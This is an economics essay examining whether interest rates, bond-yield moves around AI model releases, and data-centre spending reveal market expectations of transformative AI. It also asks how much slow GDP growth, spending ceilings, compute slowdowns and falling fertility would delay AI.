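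Companies' spending on data centres is some evidence of what they expect, because a data centre pays for itself only if customers buy its services for years. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) describes a study in which Wachter and Wachter argue that such large investment, combined with the industry's own forecasts, implies expectations of high but very uncertain GDP growth. However, companies have misjudged future demand before. They may also invest mainly to keep up with competitors, in which case the spending reflects rivalry more than expected growth.

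### Fast-growing companies in a slow-growing economy

Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown much faster than 30% a year, so sceptics of explosive growth can no longer object that no industry shows any sign of it. They had argued that if AI were going to make the whole economy grow by 30% a year, some part of it would already be growing that fast.

The companies' growth has barely affected total output because they started so small. Suppose AI services produce $100 billion in the same $30 trillion economy, or a third of one percent. If they double in a year, they add 0.3 percentage points to growth. Doubling again adds 0.7 points, and a third doubling adds 1.3. The sector would not make total output grow by about 30% until the eighth year of doubling, by the end of which it would be 256 times its original size.

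Revenue also exaggerates AI's contribution to GDP. Part of it pays for electricity and rented computers, which the national accounts already count elsewhere. Some of it replaces other spending, as when a firm cancels a contract with a translation agency and buys an AI subscription. But customers may gain far more than they pay, and revenue doesn't include that gain.

Fast growth from a low base is normal for a successful new product. Car and smartphone makers also grew quickly at first, then slowed as they ran out of new customers. Rapid revenue growth is therefore evidence against the view that AI would never sell, but does little to distinguish transformative AI from another very good product. The sector's growth rate once it is large would be better evidence. If AI services reached a tenth of the economy and still doubled every year, they would add 10 percentage points to annual economic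 growth, which would be visible in ordinary GDP statistics.

### Why interest rates depend on expected growth

The interest rate on a thirty-year loan depends on what people expect over the next thirty years, while output and revenue describe the present. The real interest rate, which is the return on lending after inflation, is therefore a promising source of evidence about people's beliefs about AI.

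The usual theory starts with someone deciding whether to spend a dollar now or lend it for a year. How much an extra dollar is worth to them depends on how much they already consume. Economists often write this value as C^(−γ), where C is consumption and γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. People are also impatient, so they value next year's benefits less, by a rate ρ (rho). If the real interest rate is r, the person is content with their choice when both uses of the dollar are worth the same:

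C₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) × C₁^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)

C₀ is consumption this year and C₁ is consumption next year. If consumption grows at rate g, then C₁ = (1 + g) × C₀, and rearranging gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

or, when the rates are small,

r = ρ + γg

People who expect to be much richer in the future would rather borrow now than save. When many people want to borrow and few want to lend, the interest rate rises until borrowing and lending balance.

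If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, the real rate should be 3% when people expect consumption to grow by 2% a year, and 31% when they expect it to grow by 30%. No rich country has had a real rate near 31% in normal times. If people see a 10% chance of 30% growth and a 90% chance of 2%, expected growth is 4.8%, and the real rate should be roughly 5.8%.

For long loans, that approximation is badly off. The correct calculation averages the value of a dollar across the possible futures instead of averaging the growth rates. The table does this for people who think growth will be either 2% or 30% in every year of the loan:

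| Chance of 30% growth | Approximate rate, from expected growth | Correct rate, one-year loan | Correct yearly rate, thirty-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 17.0% | 15.5% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 28.2% | 27.8% | 11.2% |
| 100% | 31.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% |

After thirty years of 30% growth, people would consume about 2,600 times as much as now, and repayment of an old loan would mean almost nothing to them. The price of the loan therefore depends almost entirely on the possibility that growth stays slow and the money still matters. If lenders gave explosive growth a 10% chance, the thirty-year rate would rise by less than half a percentage point. Low long-term rates are good evidence that lenders aren't confident of explosive growth, but lenders could still think it has a one-in-ten chance.

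### The study by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) used this theory to study what bond markets imply about AI. They consider two cases. One is aligned transformative AI, which does what people want and which they define as technology that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year. The other is unaligned AI that causes human extinction.

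Expected extinction would also raise interest rates, since there is no point in saving for a future that nobody will live to see. If people think there is a 30% chance of extinction within thirty years, spread evenly, they face a risk of about 1.2% a year, and lenders would want about 1.2 percentage points more interest. Expecting everyone to become 2,600 times richer would have a similar effect, because the repayment would be worth little to lenders by then. The theory therefore predicts high rates whether people are optimistic or pessimistic about AI, and high rates alone wouldn't show which outcome investors expected.

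This is one reason Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares. Share prices could rise if investors expect AI to increase company profits, but fall if they expect it to cause extinction, which would make shares worthless. The company that builds the AI may also be privately owned, or a government might take it over. Even if everything goes well, faster growth raises the interest rate at which investors discount future profits, and that can lower share prices overall. AI shares could also boom because investors expect large profits from AI, even if they expect no change in economic growth.

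To test whether growth expectations affect interest rates, Chow and colleagues used professional ten-year forecasts of growth and inflation from a dataset covering 89 countries. Where possible, they measured real rates directly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Otherwise, they subtracted forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. They also tried to remove the part of each yield that compensates lenders for the risk of default.

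When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point depending on the method. Rates moved in the predicted direction, but the effect was weaker than it would be with γ at 1. In the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to precede faster growth over the next ten to twenty years. Andrews and Farboodi report that a June 2026 version of the paper still finds both relationships.

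The regressions are good evidence that higher expected growth raises real interest rates, but poor evidence for how much rates would rise under transformative AI. Extending the half-point relationship to growth of 30% gives real rates about 15 points above normal, but that growth is many times faster than anything in the sample. Changes in expected growth also explained only 1 to 10% of the changes in real rates.

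Chow and colleagues first made their argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they pointed out that real rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low. They concluded that either markets are right and transformative AI is unlikely in that time, or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. Their later paper concludes more cautiously that monitoring real rates is a promising way to forecast AI. In it, they also use the American ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 to predict growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, but they warn against taking this calculation seriously.

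Real rates have since risen somewhat. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the American ten-year rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range, so it counts as neutral evidence. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates, according to the description of the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

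### How bond yields moved when new AI models came out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect by measuring how the yields of American government bonds changed around the release of new AI models. A yield is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond at today's price. Andrews and Farboodi compared yields from thirty trading days before each release to thirty days after, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

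If good news about AI made investors expect faster growth, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell as well, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. (An article from MIT Sloan about an earlier version, with 15 releases, reported that bond *prices* fell. Prices and yields move in opposite directions, so falling yields mean that prices rose.)

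Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters expected general AI later after 13 releases and sooner after the other 17. Yields fell clearly only around those 17 releases.

The sample is small for such a noisy market. The 30 releases each have a window of 61 trading days, all within a period of about 800 trading days, so the windows overlap heavily, especially in 2025. To check whether chance could explain the result, the researchers repeated the calculation thousands of times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a result as extreme as theirs would occur by chance about 4% of the time with windows of 15 days on either side, and about 13% of the time with 30 days on either side. For the 17 good-news releases alone, the figures are under 1% and 4%.

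Leaving out any single release did not remove the pattern, so it does not depend solely on the release of GPT-4, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out any two or three releases did not change the pattern's direction either, though it could make the result statistically insignificant. These checks make coincidence less likely but don't rule it out.

Taken literally, the result is odd. In a simple model with γ at 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that an average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. In the formula above, that corresponds to a fall of about 0.1 points in the interest rate (2 × 0.049). Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme event, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering, by 0.098 points. Over thirty releases, expected growth would fall by about 1.5 points,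 or the yearly chance of an extreme event by about 2.9 points. It is hard to believe that investors initially put that chance at 2.9% or more, or that they became so much more pessimistic about growth while AI companies were doing so well.

Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprising too, and discuss other explanations:

- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would bring in more tax. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Lustig and Paron, estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would raise the value of American government debt by $1.3 trillion and could lower yields by about 0.7 points. But the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.
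- **More saving by the rich.** If AI mainly enriches people who already save much of their income, they will look for somewhere safe to put the money, and their demand will push yields down. Growth expectations could rise at the same time.
- **Losses for the people who buy bonds.** AI might raise total consumption while lowering that of the people whose saving sets the interest rate.

None of these explains why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases may not have disappointed investors much, because forecasts of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly even then. They also report that Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Perhaps investors expect the two kinds to distribute the gains differently,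 but dividing such a small sample further makes any pattern less reliable.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. Their evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that news about AI affects the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. An investor who expected AI to be only as important as the internet might also revise their expectations about saving, taxes or inflation when a new model came out.

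### Objections to reading AI forecasts from interest rates

**Traders may not have considered transformative AI.** Interest rates reflect only what traders believe, just as a growth forecast reflects only what the forecaster believes. If few bond traders have thought carefully about machines that can do all human work, low rates are no more informative than the 2018 survey of growth experts. Chow and colleagues allow for this in their post by offering market inefficiency as an alternative explanation. They do point out that ordinary savers don't need to foresee transformative AI, as long as traders in financial markets do. The yield movements around releases suggest that bond traders have at least noticed AI, but not that they have estimated the chance of 30% growth.

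**A mistaken thirty-year rate is hard to profit from.** Markets correct mispricing when traders can make money by betting against it. A trader who thinks long-term rates are too low can borrow bonds, sell them, and buy them back later at a lower price. The bet could pay well, since the price of a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end falls by about 25% if its yield rises from 3% to 4%. The trader gains as soon as other traders change their minds, but that could take a decade, and in the meantime the trader has to pay to keep the bet open and explain the losses to clients. Someone who expects extinction has even less reason to make the bet, because they would have no time to spend the winnings. A mispriced thirty-year rate could therefore last, though a mispriced one-year rate probably would not.

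**Interest rates also move for reasons other than AI**, including ageing populations, central bank policy, government borrowing and foreign demand for safe assets. Chow and colleagues accept this, but argue that a change as large as transformative AI would outweigh these other influences. This is a strong argument against the claim that markets are sure of explosive growth, but it doesn't help with smaller probabilities. In the earlier table, a 10% chance of explosive growth raised the thirty-year rate by about 0.4 percentage points, which a change in government borrowing could easily hide.

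**Growth may not make an extra dollar less valuable.** Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues discuss cases in which the theory fails for related reasons. If AI keeps inventing new products that people badly want, an extra dollar can stay valuable however rich they become, so they still have a reason to save. The same happens if people care only about being richer than their neighbours and everyone gets richer together. In both cases, faster growth does not change interest rates, though expected extinction would still raise them.

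**The gains may go to few people.** The g in the formula is the growth that lenders expect in their own consumption, which may differ greatly from growth in total output. Chow and colleagues show that faster growth still raises interest rates in some standard models where people have unequal and uncertain incomes. But they accept that rates can fall if the change leaves savers worse off in some possible futures, because savers care most about those. Suppose the people who buy safe bonds live mainly on wages and expect AI to reduce their consumption by 1% a year. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the formula gives an interest rate of zero, whatever happens to everyone else. Caleb Maresca gets much the same result in a full model. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that can automate most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year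 while the risk-free interest rate falls close to zero. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%, because the owners of companies receive most of the gains. In such an economy, somebody who looked only at government bonds would miss the coming growth.

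## Whether slow growth would itself delay AI

Slow growth could also delay transformative AI directly, by leaving less money for chips, power stations and researchers. The length of the delay would depend on how much of the rise in AI spending comes from economic growth and how much from AI taking a larger share of the economy. Several forecasting models include both, with a ceiling on AI's share.

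### Spending ceilings in AI forecasts

Cotra's dates for TAI, as mentioned earlier, depend on when a project could afford to train a transformative model. Her best guesses about costs and spending, in her 2020 report, were roughly these:

- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending on such runs doubles every two to two and a half years until it reaches 1% of American GDP, then grows with GDP at 3% a year.
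- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until a dollar buys about 2.5 million times as much as in 2025.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit.

The research organisation Epoch AI explains in *grokking bioanchors* that Cotra based the 1% ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She considered using a share of world output instead, but thought spending on that scale would be harder to coordinate.

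With these numbers, spending reaches the ceiling between about 2042 and 2047. Until then, GDP growth has no effect on spending. If the American economy grew by 1% a year from 2025 instead of 3%, the ceiling in 2050 would be 39% lower, and falling prices and better algorithms would make up the difference in less than a year. Cotra's original median date for TAI was about 2050, so even a very weak economy would hardly have changed that date.

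Willingness to spend matters far more than economic growth. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast was that the most expensive training run would cost about $35 million by 2024, and that this cost would then double every 8.4 years. The $35 million figure already looks much too low. The most expensive training run in 2040 would cost $64 billion under Cotra's assumptions and about $120 million under the tournament's, a difference of more than 500-fold. By comparison, annual growth of 3% instead of 1% would make the economy only 34% larger over the fifteen years to 2040.

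Davidson's later *Takeoff speeds report* allows a single training run to cost about 1% of GWP, four times Cotra's ceiling. In his model, the world can spend up to 10% of GWP on computing each year, or about $10 trillion, and he thought that at most about a tenth of the world's computing could go into one run. To get the 10% figure, he started from the roughly 60% of output that now goes to human wages, and reasoned that people might pay a comparable share to run AI that did the same work. He then cut the share to 10% to allow for other costs and for AI being cheaper than people. His model usually reaches human-level AI before it reaches the spending limit.

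The main constraint in Davidson's model is how fast companies can make chips. He expects governments and companies to "wake up" to the trillions of dollars that advanced AI could earn and then buy all the chips they can get. He guessed that chip production could then grow by about 25% a year, based on munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew at 20 to 45% a year, and on the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. He called his numbers "wild guesses", but any of these growth rates would be much faster than ordinary GDP growth.

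*GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI model in which AI and economic growth drive each other. Investment pays for computing, computing automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more AI. *Announcing GATE* calls this "a powerful feedback loop". Weak growth would slow the loop by leaving less to reinvest. However, the model assumes that there is no productivity growth except from AI, so researchers can't use it to test what happens when ordinary technological progress slows down.

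The model also suggests how much the present economy could afford to invest in AI. It sets investment at the level that makes people's consumption as valuable as possible over time. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, about a fifth of world output and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate data-centre project. Real investors are less certain of the returns than the model's planner and can't capture all of them, so the figure is a poor guide to what they should have spent. But if the figure is even roughly right, expected returns limited AI investment in 2025, rather than a shortage of money.

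### How much growth is worth

Over ten years, growth of 3% instead of 1% makes an economy about 22% larger (1.03¹⁰ / 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). If AI developers receive the same share of output in both cases, they can buy 22% more computation. But the computation in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At that pace, a 22% increase takes

ln 1.22 / ln 5 ≈ 0.12 years

or about six weeks. The French AI safety centre CeSIA cites a slower rate of 4.2-fold a year since 2010, which makes it seven weeks.

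Over fifty years, the faster economy becomes about 2.7 times as large as the slower one. If AI's share of output can't rise any further, the faster economy's AI budget is also 2.7 times as large. The delay is still modest as long as technology keeps improving. If chips and algorithms each become twice as effective every two and a half years, the slower economy catches up in about 21 months. If neither can improve further, the slower economy can catch up only by spending more, and at 1% annual growth it takes about 99 years to become 2.7 times as large.

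This calculation assumes that chips improve equally fast in both economies, but a poorer economy would probably also spend less on chip research. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has recently produced about 5.2 doublings in computation per dollar. Because the returns are so high, a small cut in research eventually causes a large loss in computation per dollar. Davidson also estimated that cumulative spending has grown by 5.4% a year in recent years. If annual research budgets now started to grow two percentage points more slowly, then after fifty years a dollar would buy less than a twentieth of the computation it would otherwise have bought.

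| What happens when growth is 1% instead of 3% | Shortfall in computation | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, with training compute growing fivefold a year | 1.22-fold | 6 weeks |
| The same, with slower chip research | 1.5-fold | 3 months |
| Fifty years at a fixed share of GDP, with chips and algorithms still improving | 2.7-fold | 21 months |
| The same, with slower chip research | about 60-fold | nearly 9 years |
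| Fifty years at a fixed share of GDP, with chips and algorithms at their limits | 2.7-fold | about 99 years |

The nine-year figure is the least certain of these. It assumes that the returns to chip research stay as high as they are now, although Davidson expects them to fall as chips approach physical limits. It also assumes that research budgets follow GDP, which they may not do when chip companies are making large profits. Still, growth clearly matters little while AI's share of spending is rising fast, and much more once that share stops rising.

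### AI's share of spending is still rising

By 2026, AI's share of the economy was rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that the five largest cloud companies spent about $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, with estimates of $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. The last figure would be about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States. These totals include some spending abroad and some on things other than AI, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's figures.

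GDP growth explains almost none of the estimated $375 billion increase in the cloud companies' spending for 2026. If their spending had stayed at its 2025 share of GDP, two extra percentage points of GDP growth would have raised it by less than $8 billion.

The share can't keep doubling for long. The projected increase for 2027 is 44%, compared with almost 100% in 2026. If the five companies' spending kept growing by 44% a year, it would reach Davidson's $10 trillion ceiling in about 2033. Investors could stop well before then if the revenue disappoints them. Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", which would use up much of the room left under that ceiling.

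Developers of the most advanced models could also get more computing power by taking a larger share of existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. In principle, they could have used three to five times as much without any new data centres, though they would have had to outbid everyone else.

Someone who expects transformative AI by the early 2030s can almost ignore ordinary growth forecasts when considering what might delay it. The forecasts do matter if the expected date is 2070, because AI's share of spending will probably have stopped rising long before then.

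### What a slowdown in computing would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies how slower growth in computing, whatever its cause, would affect AI progress. It measures progress by "time horizon", which the AI evaluation organisation METR defines as how long humans take to do the software tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

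Their model has two steps. A developer's training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms together determine the time horizon:

growth of time horizon = k × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here k is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also need computing. After a while,

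growth of algorithmic efficiency = m × growth of experimental compute

where m depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments both take a constant share of all computing, the two equations combine into

growth of time horizon = k × (1 + m) × growth of total compute

If computing grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Less computing slows progress both through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments.

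Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In their forecast, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

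Reaching a ceiling on AI's share of GDP would slow AI progress much more than slow GDP growth after that point. Computing that grows fivefold each year has a continuous growth rate of about 161% (the natural logarithm of 5). If AI's share of GDP stopped rising while GDP grew by 3% a year and chips improved at Cotra's rate of 28%, computing would grow by about 31% a year. In this model, progress would slow by about 80%. If GDP grew by 1% instead of 3%, the remaining growth rate would fall by only another 6%, unless chip research slowed too.

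The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose with training compute in much the way they expected. This supports the first equation but doesn't test whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. Historical trends can't show this either, because computing, money and the number of AI researchers all grew together. METR estimated in January 2026 that time horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. Unless growth in computing sped up as much as growth in time horizon, the ratio between the two growth rates isn't as constant as the model requires.

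The model also assumes that AI can't speed up its own development simply by doing more of the research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, predicts that limits on computing will slow progress "somewhat" and that extra investment in algorithms will make up part of the loss. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. In May 2026, METR estimated one AI model's time horizon at 16 hours or more. The seven-year delay is much too long if AI systems doing research can make up for scarce computing, but it could be about right if their work is mostly limited by access to the same chips.

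### Falling fertility and the supply of researchers

Slow growth could have its largest effect on AI over a century or more. In the semi-endogenous models described earlier, technology stops improving if the number of researchers keeps falling. Robin Hanson argued in August 2023 that shrinking economies don't innovate, and in his blog post *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he predicts "a several century economic decline and innovation pause", starting in about forty years. He expects the world's population to shrink until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, make it grow again. He gives human-level AI only an "off chance" of arriving first.

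Births are falling. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told Derek Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that world fertility first fell below the replacement rate, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant, in 2023. He expects the world's population to peak about thirty years after that if the trend continues. In the Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213*, Hanson calls it a "trivial fact" that a population with fertility below replacement will eventually shrink and go extinct.

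The dates are a serious problem for Hanson's argument as a forecast about AI. The population would peak in the 2050s, and his innovation pause would start in the 2060s. Most current guesses for human-level AI are for the 2040s or sooner. Low fertility could prevent it only if AI took decades longer than most of these forecasters expect. Hanson does expect AI to take that long, but his low probability for early AI needs evidence other than birth rates.

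His argument matters more to people with long timelines. If Cotra's original probability of TAI rises evenly from 50% in 2050 to 80% in 2100, it reaches 59% in 2065. If innovation stopped completely that year, the probability would stay at 59%, 21 percentage points below the original figure for 2100.

A complete halt is also less likely in computing than elsewhere. In the earlier model with φ at −2.1, technology across the whole economy improved by only about 70% more once the number of researchers began to fall by 1% a year. Chip research has had far higher returns. Using Davidson's figure of 5.2 for those returns, and with computation per dollar now growing at a continuous rate of 28% a year, the same decline in researchers would still leave room for a further 15,000-fold improvement, if physical limits permitted it. Computation per dollar would improve about 370-fold in the first fifty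 years, which is much slower than today's pace. AI companies could also recruit from other fields. Davidson notes that papers related to covid increased almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020, although many of their authors were probably less useful than the existing experts.

### Would slower growth make AI safer?

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth would improve the chances of building friendly AI, meaning AI with aims that are good for people. He argued that people could build unfriendly AI by running many projects at once and using a lot of computing, while safety research needed a long series of insights, each building on the last. Faster growth would therefore help the dangerous projects more and leave less time for safety work. He wrote that he would prefer unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

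Paul Christiano thought the argument relied on too many uncertain claims and gave less than a 1% chance to all of them being true. Even if they were, he expected the harm from faster growth to be small. Yudkowsky replied that splitting almost any event into enough steps can make it look improbable, even if it has already happened. That is a fair warning about multiplying probabilities, but it doesn't address Christiano's point that the harm would be small.

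Katja Grace accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but thought he had the effect of growth backwards. She saw growth as more like giving everyone extra time than like speeding time up, because if output grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. A researcher with better tools and fewer chores can take a problem further before somebody else has to start again, which should favour work that depends on a long series of insights.

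All of this assumes that growth has a large effect on when AI arrives. For AI to arrive in 2055 instead of 2035, progress from 2013 onward would have had to run at about half speed, taking 42 years to do 22 years' work. A fall in GDP growth from 3% to 1% over a few decades would slow it much less than that while AI's share of spending is rising. One commenter at the time also noted that research is such a small part of world output that almost any other influence on it could outweigh growth. For example, a new cold war could weaken the economy while speeding up research with military uses.

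### When a weak economy speeds AI up, or a strong one doesn't help

Some causes of slow growth could encourage AI. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing workforces adopt more industrial robots. Ageing lowers growth by reducing the number of workers, but the shortage also makes machines more attractive. A country short of nurses and electricians has a strong reason to pay for AI that can do some of their work. However, this is mainly evidence about demand for automation, and buying more robots doesn't necessarily help anyone develop better AI.

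Governments can also pay for research that the economy seems too weak to support. According to Davidson's figures, defence research in the United States grew by about 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though space research started from very little. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American government project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027 if it took over private AI computing and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. The estimate allows for limited electricity but assumes ample money and political support. A government that feared losing a war might provide both, even during a recession.

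A financial crash could instead delay AI while long-run growth stayed healthy. Wachter and Wachter calculate that current AI investment makes sense only if productivity soon more than doubles. If investors stopped believing this, they could cut AI spending within months, even if the rest of the economy was doing well. When the dot-com boom ended in 2001, investment in telecommunications collapsed, but the American economy suffered only a mild recession. If a crash left computing budgets at half their expected level, and training compute then resumed its fivefold yearly growth, AI would be about five months behind. That is more than three times the delay from a decade of 1% growth instead of 3%. If computing didn't grow at all for two years, the delay would be about two years, yet the crash might barely affect the average growth rate through 2100.
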